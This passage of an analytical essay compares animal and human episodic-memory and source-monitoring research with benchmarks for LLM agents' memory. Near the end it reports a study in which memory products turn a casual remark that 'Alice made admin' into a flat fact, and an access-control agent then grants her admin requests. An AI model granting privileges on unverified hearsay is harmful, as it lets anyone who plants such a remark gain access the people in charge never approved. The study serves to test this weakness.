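Suppose the bookkeeping agent takes the jays' test. Its log contains two lines: "April 2, 09:00, hid worms, tray 14, left half" and "April 7, 09:00, hid peanuts, tray 14, right half." At 13:00 on April 7, somebody asks where to look first. The agent needs to look up the tray, subtract one time from another and apply the rule that worms rot, all of which a spreadsheet could do. Holding the delay constant was a clever control for the rats, but it doesn't make the test any harder for the agent, because a timestamp doesn't fade the way a memory can.

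The source test is no harder if every entry says who acted. A field reading "carried by experimenter" would be enough.

These experiments are informative about animals because nobody thinks a jay consults a stored log of events, so the dispute is about what kind of memory produces its behavior. We know that a language agent has such a log, and retrieval from it fully explains a perfect score.

An unexpected question is harder, at least for an agent that writes selective notes, because the agent has to predict what will matter later. If the owner asks whether the April 2 email wished the café luck with its new terrace, the bookkeeping agent can't answer from its short note and can only admit this or guess. The owner might well remember the terrace after glancing at the email once.

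This difficulty disappears if the software saves every input and output word for word, because the log then holds the answer whether or not anybody foresaw the question. For agents, an unexpected question therefore mostly measures how complete the record is. If no record covers a question and the answer is hard to guess, an agent with fixed weights could answer correctly only by luck. A run of such answers would suggest that the tester had overlooked a record or that the weights had changed.

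### Event benchmarks for language models

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried to say what episodic memory should mean for an agent built on a language model. They list five properties:

- Long-term storage: the memory stays available however much text the agent has processed since.
- Explicit reasoning: the agent can answer questions about the memory and reason from it.
- Single-shot learning: one exposure is enough.
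- Instance-specific content: the memory holds details of one particular occurrence.
- Contextual content: the memory ties the occurrence to when, where and why it happened.

In their scheme, semantic memory has only the first two properties on the list, and working memory has all of them except long-term storage. Among existing techniques, they rate ordinary retrieval from a store of text passages as fully supporting long-term storage and explicit reasoning, doubtful on single-shot learning and instance-specific content, and lacking context, since the passages usually come with little information about their source.

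This proposal is for engineers and includes no experiment. Adding a time, a place and a reason to each entry would supply much of what Pink and colleagues find missing. But none of the five properties concerns whose past is remembered. If somebody copied the bookkeeping agent's log into a second agent, the second agent's memory of the email could have all five.

Alexis Huet, Zied Ben-Houidi and Dario Rossi published a benchmark in 2025 that tests memory for events in long invented narratives. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) describes the standard version, which has 200 chapters and 102,870 tokens, and an extended version with 2,000 chapters. Each event has a time, a place, the people involved and a detailed description. The same people appear in many events, so a model can't answer correctly just by finding a chapter that mentions the right name. This is an advance over a word list because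 the book contains many events that nearly match a question about what one character did in a certain place on a certain date.

However, the model reads about the events rather than experiencing them, as Kent could have read about his accident. *LMEB* (2026), a collection of 22 datasets for testing search methods, shows how easily the benchmark becomes a retrieval task. It uses the events as the records to search and the questions as the queries, and counts the result as a test of "episodic memory retrieval".

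*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the rats' situation by asking agents about their own past. An agent plays either a text adventure or a survival game with pictures, while software records every step. After the agent has made its notes, a program generates about 80 questions from that run and computes the answers from the game's internal data. A typical question is how many times the agent entered the kitchen in the first 50 steps.

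GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, answered 49.7 percent correctly across 15 text games when it had the history of the game in its context window. Li and colleagues then gave it three different systems for storing and retrieving memories, and it scored 36.3, 48.8 and 49.9 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but the pattern by type of question is more interesting than the totals:

| GPT-5.1 in text games | History in context | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
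|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from one step | 76.7% | 43.4% | 42.7% | 51.4% |
| Facts from several steps | 35.7% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 34.6% |
| Order and timing | 54.1% | 53.5% | 70.1% | 62.7% |
| Trick questions, such as when something happened that never did | 46.9% | 92.1% | 87.9% | 73.5% |

All three memory systems scored much lower on single facts, perhaps because their notes left out details that seemed unimportant during the game. Poor searching would also lower the scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The same problems may explain the high scores on trick questions, because an agent that often finds nothing in its notes will often say that it can't answer, which is the correct response to these questions.

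Li and colleagues take the idea of episodic memory from psychology "without any claim that LLM agents implement human-like memory processes." They also provide a version of their test in which every system answers questions about one fixed history. Researchers could use it to compare an agent that played a game with one that only received the record of it. The two agents would need identical notes to test whether playing the game itself made a difference, because the agent that played might otherwise do better just from having made better notes.

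### The right emotion from the wrong event

Most of these benchmarks score each answer separately. In *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at what such scoring can miss. They built a store of 8,030 short "experiences" from Reddit comments that people had labeled with one of 11 emotions, such as joy, embarrassment and disappointment. For 1,103 of these experiences, a language model wrote a question asking the agent to recall it. The software then picked one record from the store, and the researchers checked whether it was the right record and whether the emotion was right.

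One study compared five ways of searching. In one, the software ignored the facts and chose the record whose emotional tone best matched the question. It found the right emotion for 28.65 percent of the questions but the right experience for only 4.44 percent. If someone asks how they felt when they won their first award, the software may therefore correctly answer that they were delighted, but base that answer on a record of them passing an exam.

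Xie and colleagues separate the two kinds of success with a simple calculation. For question i, let Eᵢ be 1 if the software found the right experience and 0 if it didn't, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the emotion was right and 0 if it wasn't. With N questions:

- Both right: (1/N) Σ EᵢAᵢ
- Right emotion, wrong experience: (1/N) Σ (1 − Eᵢ)Aᵢ

The two add up to the ordinary score for emotion. The search by emotional tone scored 28.65 percent, the sum of 4.44 percent and 24.21 percent, so about five in six of its correct emotions came from some other event. This isn't surprising in a store with thousands of records and 11 emotions, since many records share each emotion.

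A real product would not search by emotion alone. The other four methods used the facts and found the right experience about 72 percent of the time, but the problem remained on a smaller scale. When the software searched by facts only, it picked the wrong experience for 313 questions, and the emotion was still right for 107 of them.

One of the methods also showed the opposite failure. It searched by facts, then inferred the emotion by comparing the record with typical examples of each emotion instead of reading the stored label. It found the right experience for 71.62 percent of the questions and the right emotion for 63.74 percent. It got both right for 53.58 percent. Given the two separate figures, this share could have been anywhere from 35.36 percent, with the least possible overlap in errors, to 63.74 percent, with the most.

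Getting separate details right doesn't establish that an agent recalls one event. Suppose a bookkeeping agent reports that the March invoice bounced the first time and that the customer was annoyed. The owner can confirm that an invoice bounced in March and that a customer was annoyed in March, but they may have been different customers. If so, a tester who scores the two details separately will give full marks for an event that never took place. The tester therefore has to score the combination, preferably with other events in the agent's memory store that share some of the details.

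Animal researchers reached the same conclusion and call the property binding. Zentall describes pigeons that learned to report what a stimulus was, where it had been and how long ago they had seen it. When the experimenters asked about two of these features in succession, the answers didn't fit a single integrated memory. Rats did better in a 2014 experiment that Crystal reviews. They repeated the chocolate test in two rooms, one right after the other, with identical mazes and many similar cues. A rat that had stored the details separately would have mixed up the rooms, but the rats performed about as well with two rooms as with one.

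A log binds the details of an event almost automatically, because it stores them on the same line. In four of Xie and colleagues' five methods, the stored record included the emotion, so finding the right record guaranteed the right emotion. A binding test can catch an agent that assembles a plausible past from pieces, but an agent that copies the right line will pass, even if, as in this experiment, the line describes something that happened to a stranger on Reddit.

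Xie and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write replies based on the retrieved records. In one condition they told the model which emotion to express. In another they used steering, which pushed the model's internal activity toward that emotion while it wrote. Averaged over the five search methods, steering raised the share of replies with the right emotion from 29 to 40 percent. The steered replies also scored slightly lower on an automatic measure of how well they supported the facts of the original experience.

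## Separating remembered events from general knowledge

Psychologists also argue that memory for events is a separate kind of memory because some people lose it but keep their general knowledge. When brain damage impairs performance on one task but not another, researchers call the pattern a dissociation and usually infer that the two tasks depend on at least partly different systems.

The amnesic patient K.C. could still play bridge, but he was injured as an adult and had presumably learned the game before then. Perhaps people need event memory to acquire knowledge, even if they can later use that knowledge without it.

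### "I always take the lift!"

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus, one at birth, one by age 4 and one at age 9. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events. Yet they attended ordinary schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were average or a little below. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues proposed that people need the hippocampus to remember events but not to learn facts, an idea Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) thought made good sense.

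Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe Jon, who has had developmental amnesia since infancy. He often visits their laboratory in London and normally takes the lift up from the underground station. One day the lift was out of order, so he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he confidently said he had taken the lift. When asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!"

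The bookkeeping agent would do the same if it had lost its April 2 note but still said it sent the March invoice, inferring this from the fact that invoices always go out. Elward and Vargha-Khadem remark that such patients answer questions about particular events so sensibly that they can seem to have no memory problem.

The pattern also holds in a larger group of eighteen patients. Their average IQ was 95, close to the population average of 100, but their average memory score was 61 on a similar scale, compared with 108 for matched controls. They did very well on tests of vocabulary and of how things go together, but badly on a test of everyday memory, with tasks such as delivering a message or finding a belonging again.

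Memory for events and memory for facts are harder to separate in people who become amnesic as adults. A patient called P.S., whose hippocampus was damaged when she was 40, kept her old vocabulary but was poor at learning words and famous names that appeared after her injury. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganize itself to learn facts without the hippocampus, which an adult brain mostly can't do. They also note that the tests of facts and the tests of events aren't matched, so the sizes of the two deficits can't be compared directly.

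### How one system can look like two

If two tests aren't matched for difficulty, a patient may fail one and pass the other simply because one is harder. The traditional remedy is a double dissociation, in which a second patient or experimental condition produces the opposite pattern. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that even this isn't enough, since one process can produce both single and double dissociations.

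A single ability can produce a double dissociation. Suppose one ability, scored from 0 to 10, determines performance on both an easy test and a hard test. People get full marks on the easy test once their ability reaches 5, and they score nothing on the hard test until it rises above 5. A distraction that lowers ability from 5 to 3 then reduces scores only on the easy test, while an illness that lowers it from 8 to 5 reduces scores only on the hard test.

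Dunn and Kirsner propose looking for a "reversed association" instead. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij define this as a pattern in which scores on two tasks rise together between one pair of conditions, but one rises and the other falls between another pair. A single ability can't produce this pattern if more of it always moves a given task's score in the same direction. Kadlec and van Rooij add that the pattern doesn't prove that the two processes are independent, although Dunn and Kirsner thought it did. If one process weakens as the other grows stronger, scores on a task that uses both can first rise and then fall.

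Valentine, an 18-year-old amnesic patient whom Elward and Vargha-Khadem also discuss, comes close to meeting this standard. She recalled fewer events from her life than other people her age but did better on recent facts about her life, such as the names of teachers. Healthy people probably do better on both tests for last month than for ten years ago. If so, that pattern and Valentine's results together form a reversed association, which is decent evidence for two processes, though it rests on one person.

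Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 older models on sentences they had never seen. To test recognition, Orhan checked whether a model's loss (how badly it predicts a text) was lower on a studied sentence than on a new one. After a single exposure, nearly all the models recognized the studied sentences almost perfectly. To test recall, Orhan gave the models the first half of a studied sentence to complete, which they could do only after about three exposures. Recall also faded faster than recognition when training continued on other text.

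This looks like familiarity without recollection, but the probability the model assigns to the studied sentence could explain all of it. Training raises that probability, and a small increase is enough to pass a recognition test, where the studied sentence only has to be more probable than a new one. Exact recall is harder because the correct word has to be the most probable at every step.

### "Remember" and "know" answers

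Researchers can also ask people which kind of memory they are using. Tulving's question about whether people "remember" or "know" that a word was on a list became a standard procedure, and later researchers tightened the instructions. In the first experiment of *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence* (Yonelinas, 2001), people could answer "remember" only if they could tell the experimenter something about the moment they saw the word, such as what it looked like or what they were thinking. They answered "know" if they believed the word had been on the list but couldn't recall any such detail.

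Yonelinas had 18 students read words aloud, half of them while also doing a small task with numbers. They gave "remember" answers to 45 percent of the words they had studied with full attention and 29 percent of the others. For "know" the figures were 38 and 45 percent, so it might seem that distraction strengthens familiarity. But people can answer "know" only when they haven't already answered "remember." Yonelinas therefore divides the rate of "know" answers by the share of words that remain:

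F = K / (1 − R)

This gives about 0.69 with full attention and 0.63 with distraction, so familiarity fell slightly.

Signal detection theory offers a simpler explanation of the original figures. Memories of the words may differ only in strength, with people answering "remember" when the strength is above a high cut-off and "know" when it is above only a lower one. A "remember" answer would then express little more than confidence. Distraction would weaken the memories, so some words would fall below the high cut-off but stay above the lower one, making "know" answers more common.

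Dunn (2004), in *Remember-Know*, used 72 studies with 400 different conditions to check five arguments against this account, which many psychologists thought the evidence had ruled out. According to Wixted and Stretch (2004), in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, Dunn showed that the account is fully compatible with the findings cited against it.

Yonelinas reasonably replies that different methods agree. Estimates from "remember" and "know" answers nearly matched those from people's confidence ratings and from Larry Jacoby's process dissociation, which doesn't ask people about their experience. It would be odd for the methods to agree so closely if they measured different things.

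The two sides are closer than they seem. Wixted and Stretch point out that recollection and familiarity may both exist and add up to one overall strength, on which people base each decision. If so, a "remember" answer doesn't isolate either process. *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong* (Ingram, Mickes and Wixted, 2012) makes the related point that confidence is a poor guide to which process is involved if each can be weak or strong.

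For a language model, the confidence account is the main alternative to rule out. A model that says "remember" when it assigns "yes" a very high probability, and "know" when the probability is lower, would give much the same pattern of answers as the students. Asking for a detail helps more, because a tester can check it. But an agent that has retrieved a full record of the event can supply plenty of details.

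### Jacoby's subtraction

In 1991, Jacoby introduced process dissociation, a method that sets recollection against familiarity and uses people's mistakes to estimate each. *Attention, memory and consciousness*, a 2026 review of the method, describes one of his experiments. People read some words, solved anagrams of others, and then heard a list of further words. In the "inclusion" test, they had to say "old" to any word they had read, unscrambled or heard. In the "exclusion" test, they had to say "old" only to the words they had heard.

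Somebody who recollects reading a word will accept it in the first test and reject it in the second. If the word merely seems familiar, they will accept it in both. Let R be the probability of recollecting where an item came from and F the probability that it seems familiar. The rates of "old" answers to the words that people should reject in the exclusion test are then:

- Inclusion: I = R + F(1 − R)
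- Exclusion: E = F(1 − R)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = I − E. Dividing E by 1 − R gives F.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent handled 100 invoices in March and 100 in April, with random invoice numbers that don't reveal the month. When told to accept any invoice it has handled, it accepts 80 of the March ones, so I = 0.80. When told to accept only April invoices, it wrongly accepts 30 of the March ones, so E = 0.30. Then R = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and F = 0.30 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The agent apparently recollects the month for half of the March invoices, and 60% of them seem familiar.

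The figure for familiarity depends heavily on how the two processes are related. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* lists three possibilities, which give three different results from the same data:

| Assumption | Inclusion | Exclusion | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: an item can be recollected, familiar, both or neither | R + F(1 − R) | F(1 − R) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
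| Exclusivity: no item is both | R + F | F | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Redundancy: every recollected item is also familiar | F | F − R | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Jacoby assumed independence, as does Yonelinas's formula for "know" answers. The evidence in people counts against exclusivity, but redundancy is harder to dismiss.

The method also needs R and F to stay the same in both tests, or the subtraction is meaningless. In people, they sometimes change. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports an experiment in which the estimate of familiarity changed with the mix of test items and with how much attention people could pay, although familiarity is supposed to work automatically. Researchers also have to correct for guessing, because if the agent says yes to invoices it never handled, some of its other yes answers are probably guesses too.

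A language model is unlikely to meet these conditions. The model computes its answer from text that includes the instruction, so changing "any invoice" to "only April invoices" can change every probability, and we can't expect any automatic process to stay constant. A model that sometimes overlooks the word "only" will accept March invoices in the exclusion test, and the formula will count those errors as familiarity. Independence is also doubtful, because a retrieved note usually contains the invoice number and the date on the same line. An agent that finds the note gets both, which is closer to redundancy than to independence.

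It's also unclear what familiarity would be in this agent. Its weights are fixed, so handling an invoice can't change them in a way that makes the number seem familiar later. The 0.60 would have to come from undated notes, misread instructions or guesses. An agent that keeps training on its own experience could be different, since Orhan's models became measurably more "familiar" with a sentence after one exposure.

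A tester could at least check the assumptions. Jacoby argued that if R and F are independent, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. A tester might delete the dates from half of the agent's notes. The estimate of R should then fall for the invoices in those notes, and F should stay at 0.60. If both change, the estimates don't describe two separate processes. But Jacoby had to infer recollection from errors because he couldn't observe it directly, whereas a tester can already see in the agent's log which notes the software retrieved.

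### Deleting the store

Memory for events can be separated from general knowledge much more cleanly in an agent than in any patient. If the developer deletes the external store, the bookkeeping agent can no longer report the email of April 2 but can still explain what an invoice is. The developer can produce the reverse by keeping the store and replacing the model with one that has little knowledge of bookkeeping. The new agent could report the date of the email but might not be able to explain what a due date is for.

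This is a perfect double dissociation, but it shows only that the records and the general knowledge are stored separately, which we already knew from the design. Any two separate stores would dissociate this way, because destroying one leaves the other intact. A dissociation was informative in K.C. and Jon because nobody knew beforehand how the brain divides these functions.

The division between the store and the weights matches Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory only loosely. The store may also hold general knowledge, such as the rule that invoices go out in the first week of the month. Deleting everything in the store removes this rule along with the record of April 2. What the agent loses therefore depends on whether the information was in the store or the weights, and both can hold events and facts.

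### An answer from the text or from the weights

A more informative test would show whether a model can identify which of its answers came from its context window and which came from its weights. Jon couldn't tell that his answer about the lift came from habit.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for a sign of whether an answer came from its weights or from the passage it was given. They needed answers whose source was certain, so they built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they picked a name and tested whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the answer had to come from the weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the passage. The model then completed a sentence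 such as "The river is called ...".

Brink and colleagues recorded the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models wrote their answers. Hidden states are the numbers a network computes between input and output. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the source from these numbers. The better probes scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives roughly 0.5. Classifiers that received only the words of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carries some information about the source, but far less than the hidden states do.

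The probe might be detecting something simpler, such as whether the answer appears anywhere in the prompt. Brink and colleagues therefore tried passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The simple linear probe fell to 0.72, and a more complex one to 0.54, barely above chance. The linear probe therefore detects more than the answer's presence, but that presence still causes some errors. When a known fact came with an irrelevant passage, the linear probe classified 92 percent of answers as coming from the weights, so it isn't just detecting that a passage is there.

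Brink and colleagues also tried questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe traced 87 percent of these answers to the passage, and they conclude that models strongly prefer supplied text. But the probe is the only evidence of which source the model used, and a probe that only detected the answer's presence in the prompt would give a similar figure.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) examines that overlap. It tests four existing methods of context attribution, which score each piece of the supplied text by how much it contributed to the answer. Most of them remove a piece and measure how much the answer changes.

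Trinh and colleagues trained models on one set of cybersecurity documents, held out another set, and gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from each set. The content of the passages from the training set was both in the context window and, at least in part, in the weights. If the scores carried information about the source, a rule based on them should have separated the two groups of passages. The best method was 52 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

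Removing a passage doesn't remove the same information if the model also learned it in training. If the bookkeeping agent's notes say that an invoice needs a due date, deleting that line will hardly change the agent's answers, so the line gets a low score, as does an irrelevant line about the weather.

The result is limited in scope. These methods were not designed to sort passages by source, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules that turned scores into labels. The labels also record whether a passage was in the training data, which is not quite the same as whether the model drew on its weights for a given answer. The four methods did not include the AttriWiki probe. The two studies are compatible, since a probe can identify the source well when only one source is available, while methods based on removing text fail when both are.

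An agent can often draw on both a stored record of an event and the general knowledge in its weights. The note about the March invoice records exactly what the model would expect from general knowledge, but the model could know only from a record that an invoice went out two months late.

### What a probe can read and what a model can report

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about an answer's source. The model may still be unable to use that information when someone asks where the answer came from.

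Jon told researchers that he remembered a few events from his life and only knew that many others had happened. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a brain-imaging study in which his hippocampus was more active for the events he said he remembered, so his reports agreed with an outside measurement.

Brink and colleagues measured only hidden states and didn't ask the models about their sources. Their experiment could be extended by asking the model whether the name came from the passage or from what it already knew. In the ordinary cases, a correct answer wouldn't prove much, because the model can reread the passage and check for the name, as any outsider could. Passages that mention the answer in an unrelated context are more useful. They contain the name whichever source the model used, so rereading wouldn't reveal the source, and consistently correct answers would be better evidence that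 the model has access to its own processing.

Such a model would know when it was relying on supplied text, though not whose past the text described.

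## Source monitoring tests

If a business owner asks a bookkeeping agent who offered a café a discount, the agent has to find the offer in its records and also determine whether the discount was its own suggestion, the owner's decision or the café's request. Psychologists call this kind of judgment source monitoring and have studied it in people for more than forty years. Researchers have recently begun to give language models similar tests.

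### How people work out where a memory came from

In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what people perceived from what they only thought or imagined. Johnson later described the worry behind the theory in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*: if people construct their memories, something must keep them from "careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication."

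*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a broader framework that also covers questions such as which of two friends made a rude remark, or whether someone said a thing aloud or only thought it. Its central idea is that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories carry no label that names their source. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and more context, such as the place and time, while memories of imagined events tend to keep more traces of the thinking that produced them. For example, someone who remembers struggling to come up with a word will conclude that she thought of it herself.

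People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing, but sometimes they reason more deliberately ("Anna can't have told me, because she was away that week"). Both methods can go wrong. People can mistake a vividly imagined scene for a real one, and they sometimes plagiarize by accident because they take somebody else's idea for their own. When they have to answer very fast, they can recognize an item before they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it.

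The errors are good evidence that people infer the source of a memory. Henkel and Franklin's *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* reports three studies in which people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen. They made more errors when there were more lookalikes. If each memory were labeled as seen or imagined, the other objects should make no difference.

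### Telling sources apart or favoring one answer

Suppose a tester shows the bookkeeping agent 50 emails that it drafted and 50 that the owner drafted, and asks who drafted each one. An agent that always answers "the owner" will be right about all 50 of the owner's emails, even though it can't tell the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory separately measures how well an agent tells them apart and how strongly it favors one answer.

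Let H, the hit rate, be the share of its own emails that the agent claims. Let FA, the false alarm rate, be the share of the owner's emails that it wrongly claims. Then:

- Ability to tell them apart: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- Preference for one answer: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.20) = −0.84.

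If the agent claims 40 of its own 50 emails and 10 of the owner's 50, H is 0.80 and FA is 0.20. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c = 0. A d′ of zero means the agent claims both kinds at the same rate. A positive c means it is biased against claiming emails, and a negative c means it is biased toward claiming them.

| Agent | Own emails correct | Owner's emails correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
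| No preference | 80% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Reluctant to claim emails | 50% | 95% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Nearly always answers "you did" | 10% | 90% | 0 | 1.28 |

The reluctant agent distinguishes its own drafts from the owner's about as well as the agent with no preference, but its overall accuracy is 72.5 percent, not 80 percent. The agent that nearly always answers "you did" can't distinguish them at all, yet its overall accuracy would be 82 percent if the owner had drafted 90 of the 100 emails.

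### Supplied words and invented words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human experiment on reality monitoring for language models. For each pair of words, the model either copies the second word or, if it is blank, invents one. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Example*, part of the documentation for the software that ran the experiment, gives "apple" with "fruit" as a complete pair and "table" with a blank as an incomplete one. The model then judges whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The pairs came from 36 of the word lists that psychologists use to induce false memories.

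Ranjan and colleagues tested six open models: Gemma 3 with 12 billion and with 27 billion parameters, a version of each that its developer trained to tolerate compression, Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 4 16×17B. They arranged the conversation in three ways:

- Single-Turn: the model completes the pair, rates how related the words are, judges the source and gives its confidence, all in one reply.
- Trial-Chain: the model does the same four things in four successive turns.
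- Episodic-Chain: the model first completes 10 or 20 pairs. It then sees the first word of each pair again and judges where the second word came from. In half of the runs, it gets feedback on every answer.

In the two immediate tests, every model correctly identified all the words it had invented, which isn't surprising because the blank was still in its context. Accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 correctly identified 94.4 percent of them in Single-Turn and all of them in Trial-Chain, while the smaller Gemma identified only 47.9 percent in Trial-Chain.

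Some of these errors began when a model failed to copy the supplied word, which the smaller Gemma did in 63.2 percent of Single-Turn trials. If it wrote "pie" when the supplied word was "fruit," then "internal" is arguably the right answer, because "pie" came from the model. But copying failures don't explain all the errors. In Trial-Chain, the same model copied about nine in ten words correctly and still misjudged the source of almost half of those.

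After the delay, the pattern reversed. Averaged over all conditions, the models correctly identified the source of 66.4 percent of the supplied words and 47.6 percent of the words they had generated themselves. Ranjan and colleagues consider this consistent with Johnson and Raye's theory, in which memories of perceived items contain richer detail that can be used later to judge their source.

The d′ scores suggest that the reversal is mostly a change in which answer the models favored, so it is weak evidence that supplied words left a better trace. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models, so they could barely tell the two kinds of words apart. They seem to have favored the answer "external," which raises accuracy on supplied words and lowers it on invented ones. The compression-tolerant version of the larger Gemma is an extreme case. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback,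 it was wrong about every word it had invented. In the immediate tests, most of the models had leaned toward "internal."

Llama 3.3 was the exception. Its d′ without feedback was 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20.

### What feedback changed

Feedback almost eliminated the difference between supplied and invented words, at least on average:

| Condition | Supplied words correct | Invented words correct | Average of the two |
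|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The average of the two hardly changed, so feedback made the models more balanced but not more accurate overall. But individual models responded to feedback very differently.

Llama 3.3 improved. After 10 pairs its d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.28, when even a perfect run would score only about 2.8. (With five words of each kind, researchers have to adjust rates of 0 and 1 slightly, because z would otherwise be infinite.)

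Llama 3.3's confidence ratings became misleading at the same time. The measure used here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Uninformative ratings would score 0.5. Llama 3.3 with feedback scored 0.34, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence ratings than its right ones. This figure includes only runs with at least one error.

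With feedback, the model's confidence became a better guide among supplied words alone, so it would be too strong to conclude that the model had lost track of its own accuracy. But if a model is less confident about the kind of word it gets right more often, higher confidence will go with lower accuracy when both kinds are combined, even if the ratings are informative within each kind. Someone who relies on the ratings would still be misled, because in practice nobody sorts the answers by their true source first.

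With feedback, the smaller Gemma's d′ fell to −0.95, meaning it chose the wrong answer more often than it would have by guessing. A model with no information about the source should score around zero, so the smaller Gemma may have had the information and applied it backwards.

The model may instead have repeated the correct answer to the previous question, which the feedback supplies. With five words of each kind in random order, a model that always did this would be right only four times in nine on average, because one word of that kind has already been used. It would do far worse if the two kinds alternated. Ranjan and colleagues write that they presented the pairs in random order. The first four study pairs in one of their data files, which psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task* reprints, alternate between invented and supplied words, but four pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

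### Was the answer still in the text?

Text in the context window doesn't fade during a delay, but software may have removed some of it. According to psychscanner, the program sent the whole conversation with every question in the delayed test. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama at its default context length. When a conversation exceeds that length, Ollama drops the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and the latest message. If that happened here, the model could only guess about the first words on the list.

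Ollama's FAQ gives the default context length as 4,096 tokens. Newer versions choose a length based on the computer's graphics memory, and Ollama's *Context length* page lists values from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. The data file that psychscanner reprints dates from November 1, 2025, when the 4,096-token default probably applied.

Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the runs without feedback should have fit, because each message is only a few dozen tokens long. Missing text therefore probably doesn't explain why most of the models scored near zero. Feedback adds roughly a hundred tokens to each message, so a run with 20 pairs and 20 questions could easily have gone over the limit. That could explain why Llama 4's accuracy with feedback rose steadily during the shorter runs but fell sharply during the longer ones. However, models also tend to do worse on longer texts that are within the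 limit, so settling this would require knowing how many tokens the model received in each run.

If the early messages were still there, the model could look up the answer. The user's message contains either the second word or a blank, so the model would only have to find "table" and check what came after it. The role labels, which mark each message as coming from the user or from the model, don't reveal the answer, because the model has to write the second word in either case. In the runs with feedback, the message after each trial also names that trial's type.

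People who take this kind of test have to rely on memory, whereas the models could still refer to the original material during the test. Llama 3.3's high score shows that it could use that material, and the other models' low scores show that they mostly didn't. Neither result shows whether a model can infer the source of a word from what its memory of the word is like.

The low scores may also have mundane causes. The test instructions refer to "the word you reported as word_2", but a model reports a second word even when it only copies that word. The reply must also contain only a judgment and a confidence rating, so the model can't write out the pair before answering.

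For these reasons, the results probably don't extend to current frontier models. The six models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and Ranjan and colleagues limit their comparisons to these six. Newer models are much better at finding a detail in a long conversation, and many reason in writing before they answer. They would probably pass the delayed test easily, but they would do so by reading the answer in the earlier conversation.

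Ranjan and colleagues also suggest that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token, not how many it has in total. Llama 4 is the largest of the six models but activates only part of its network for each token, and it did about as well as the smaller models. The explanation is plausible but rests on a single model of that type.

### How hearsay becomes a fact in the store

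Once a conversation is gone, an agent can tell who said something only if its notes record the speaker. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether agents' notes do this.

Kwon's main example is an agent that controls access to files. Alice has the lowest clearance level, "viewer," but somebody mentions in passing that she is now an "admin." Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to extract facts from the conversation. A third store, for comparison, keeps every message word for word. One message was mostly about a broken coffee machine but added that Alice "made admin last Friday." mem0 turned this remark into "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

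Kwon checked whether each stored note still gave any sign that a claim was only something somebody had said. Notes from mem0 and LangMem never did, while the word-for-word store always kept that information. When an agent later read the notes from mem0, it granted Alice every request that an admin could make.

Most of the original remarks are casual but not uncertain ("FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday"), although Kwon describes them as hedged. The products mainly removed the speaker and the casual setting. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence that stores also remove doubt. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat statement of the promotion in 11 of 12 cases, but it did not do this with "probably."

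Removing the speaker and removing the doubt could have different effects on the agent that reads the note. Kwon therefore put the false claim directly into the prompt in seven wordings, without any memory product. This table gives the share of requests that each model wrongly granted:

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
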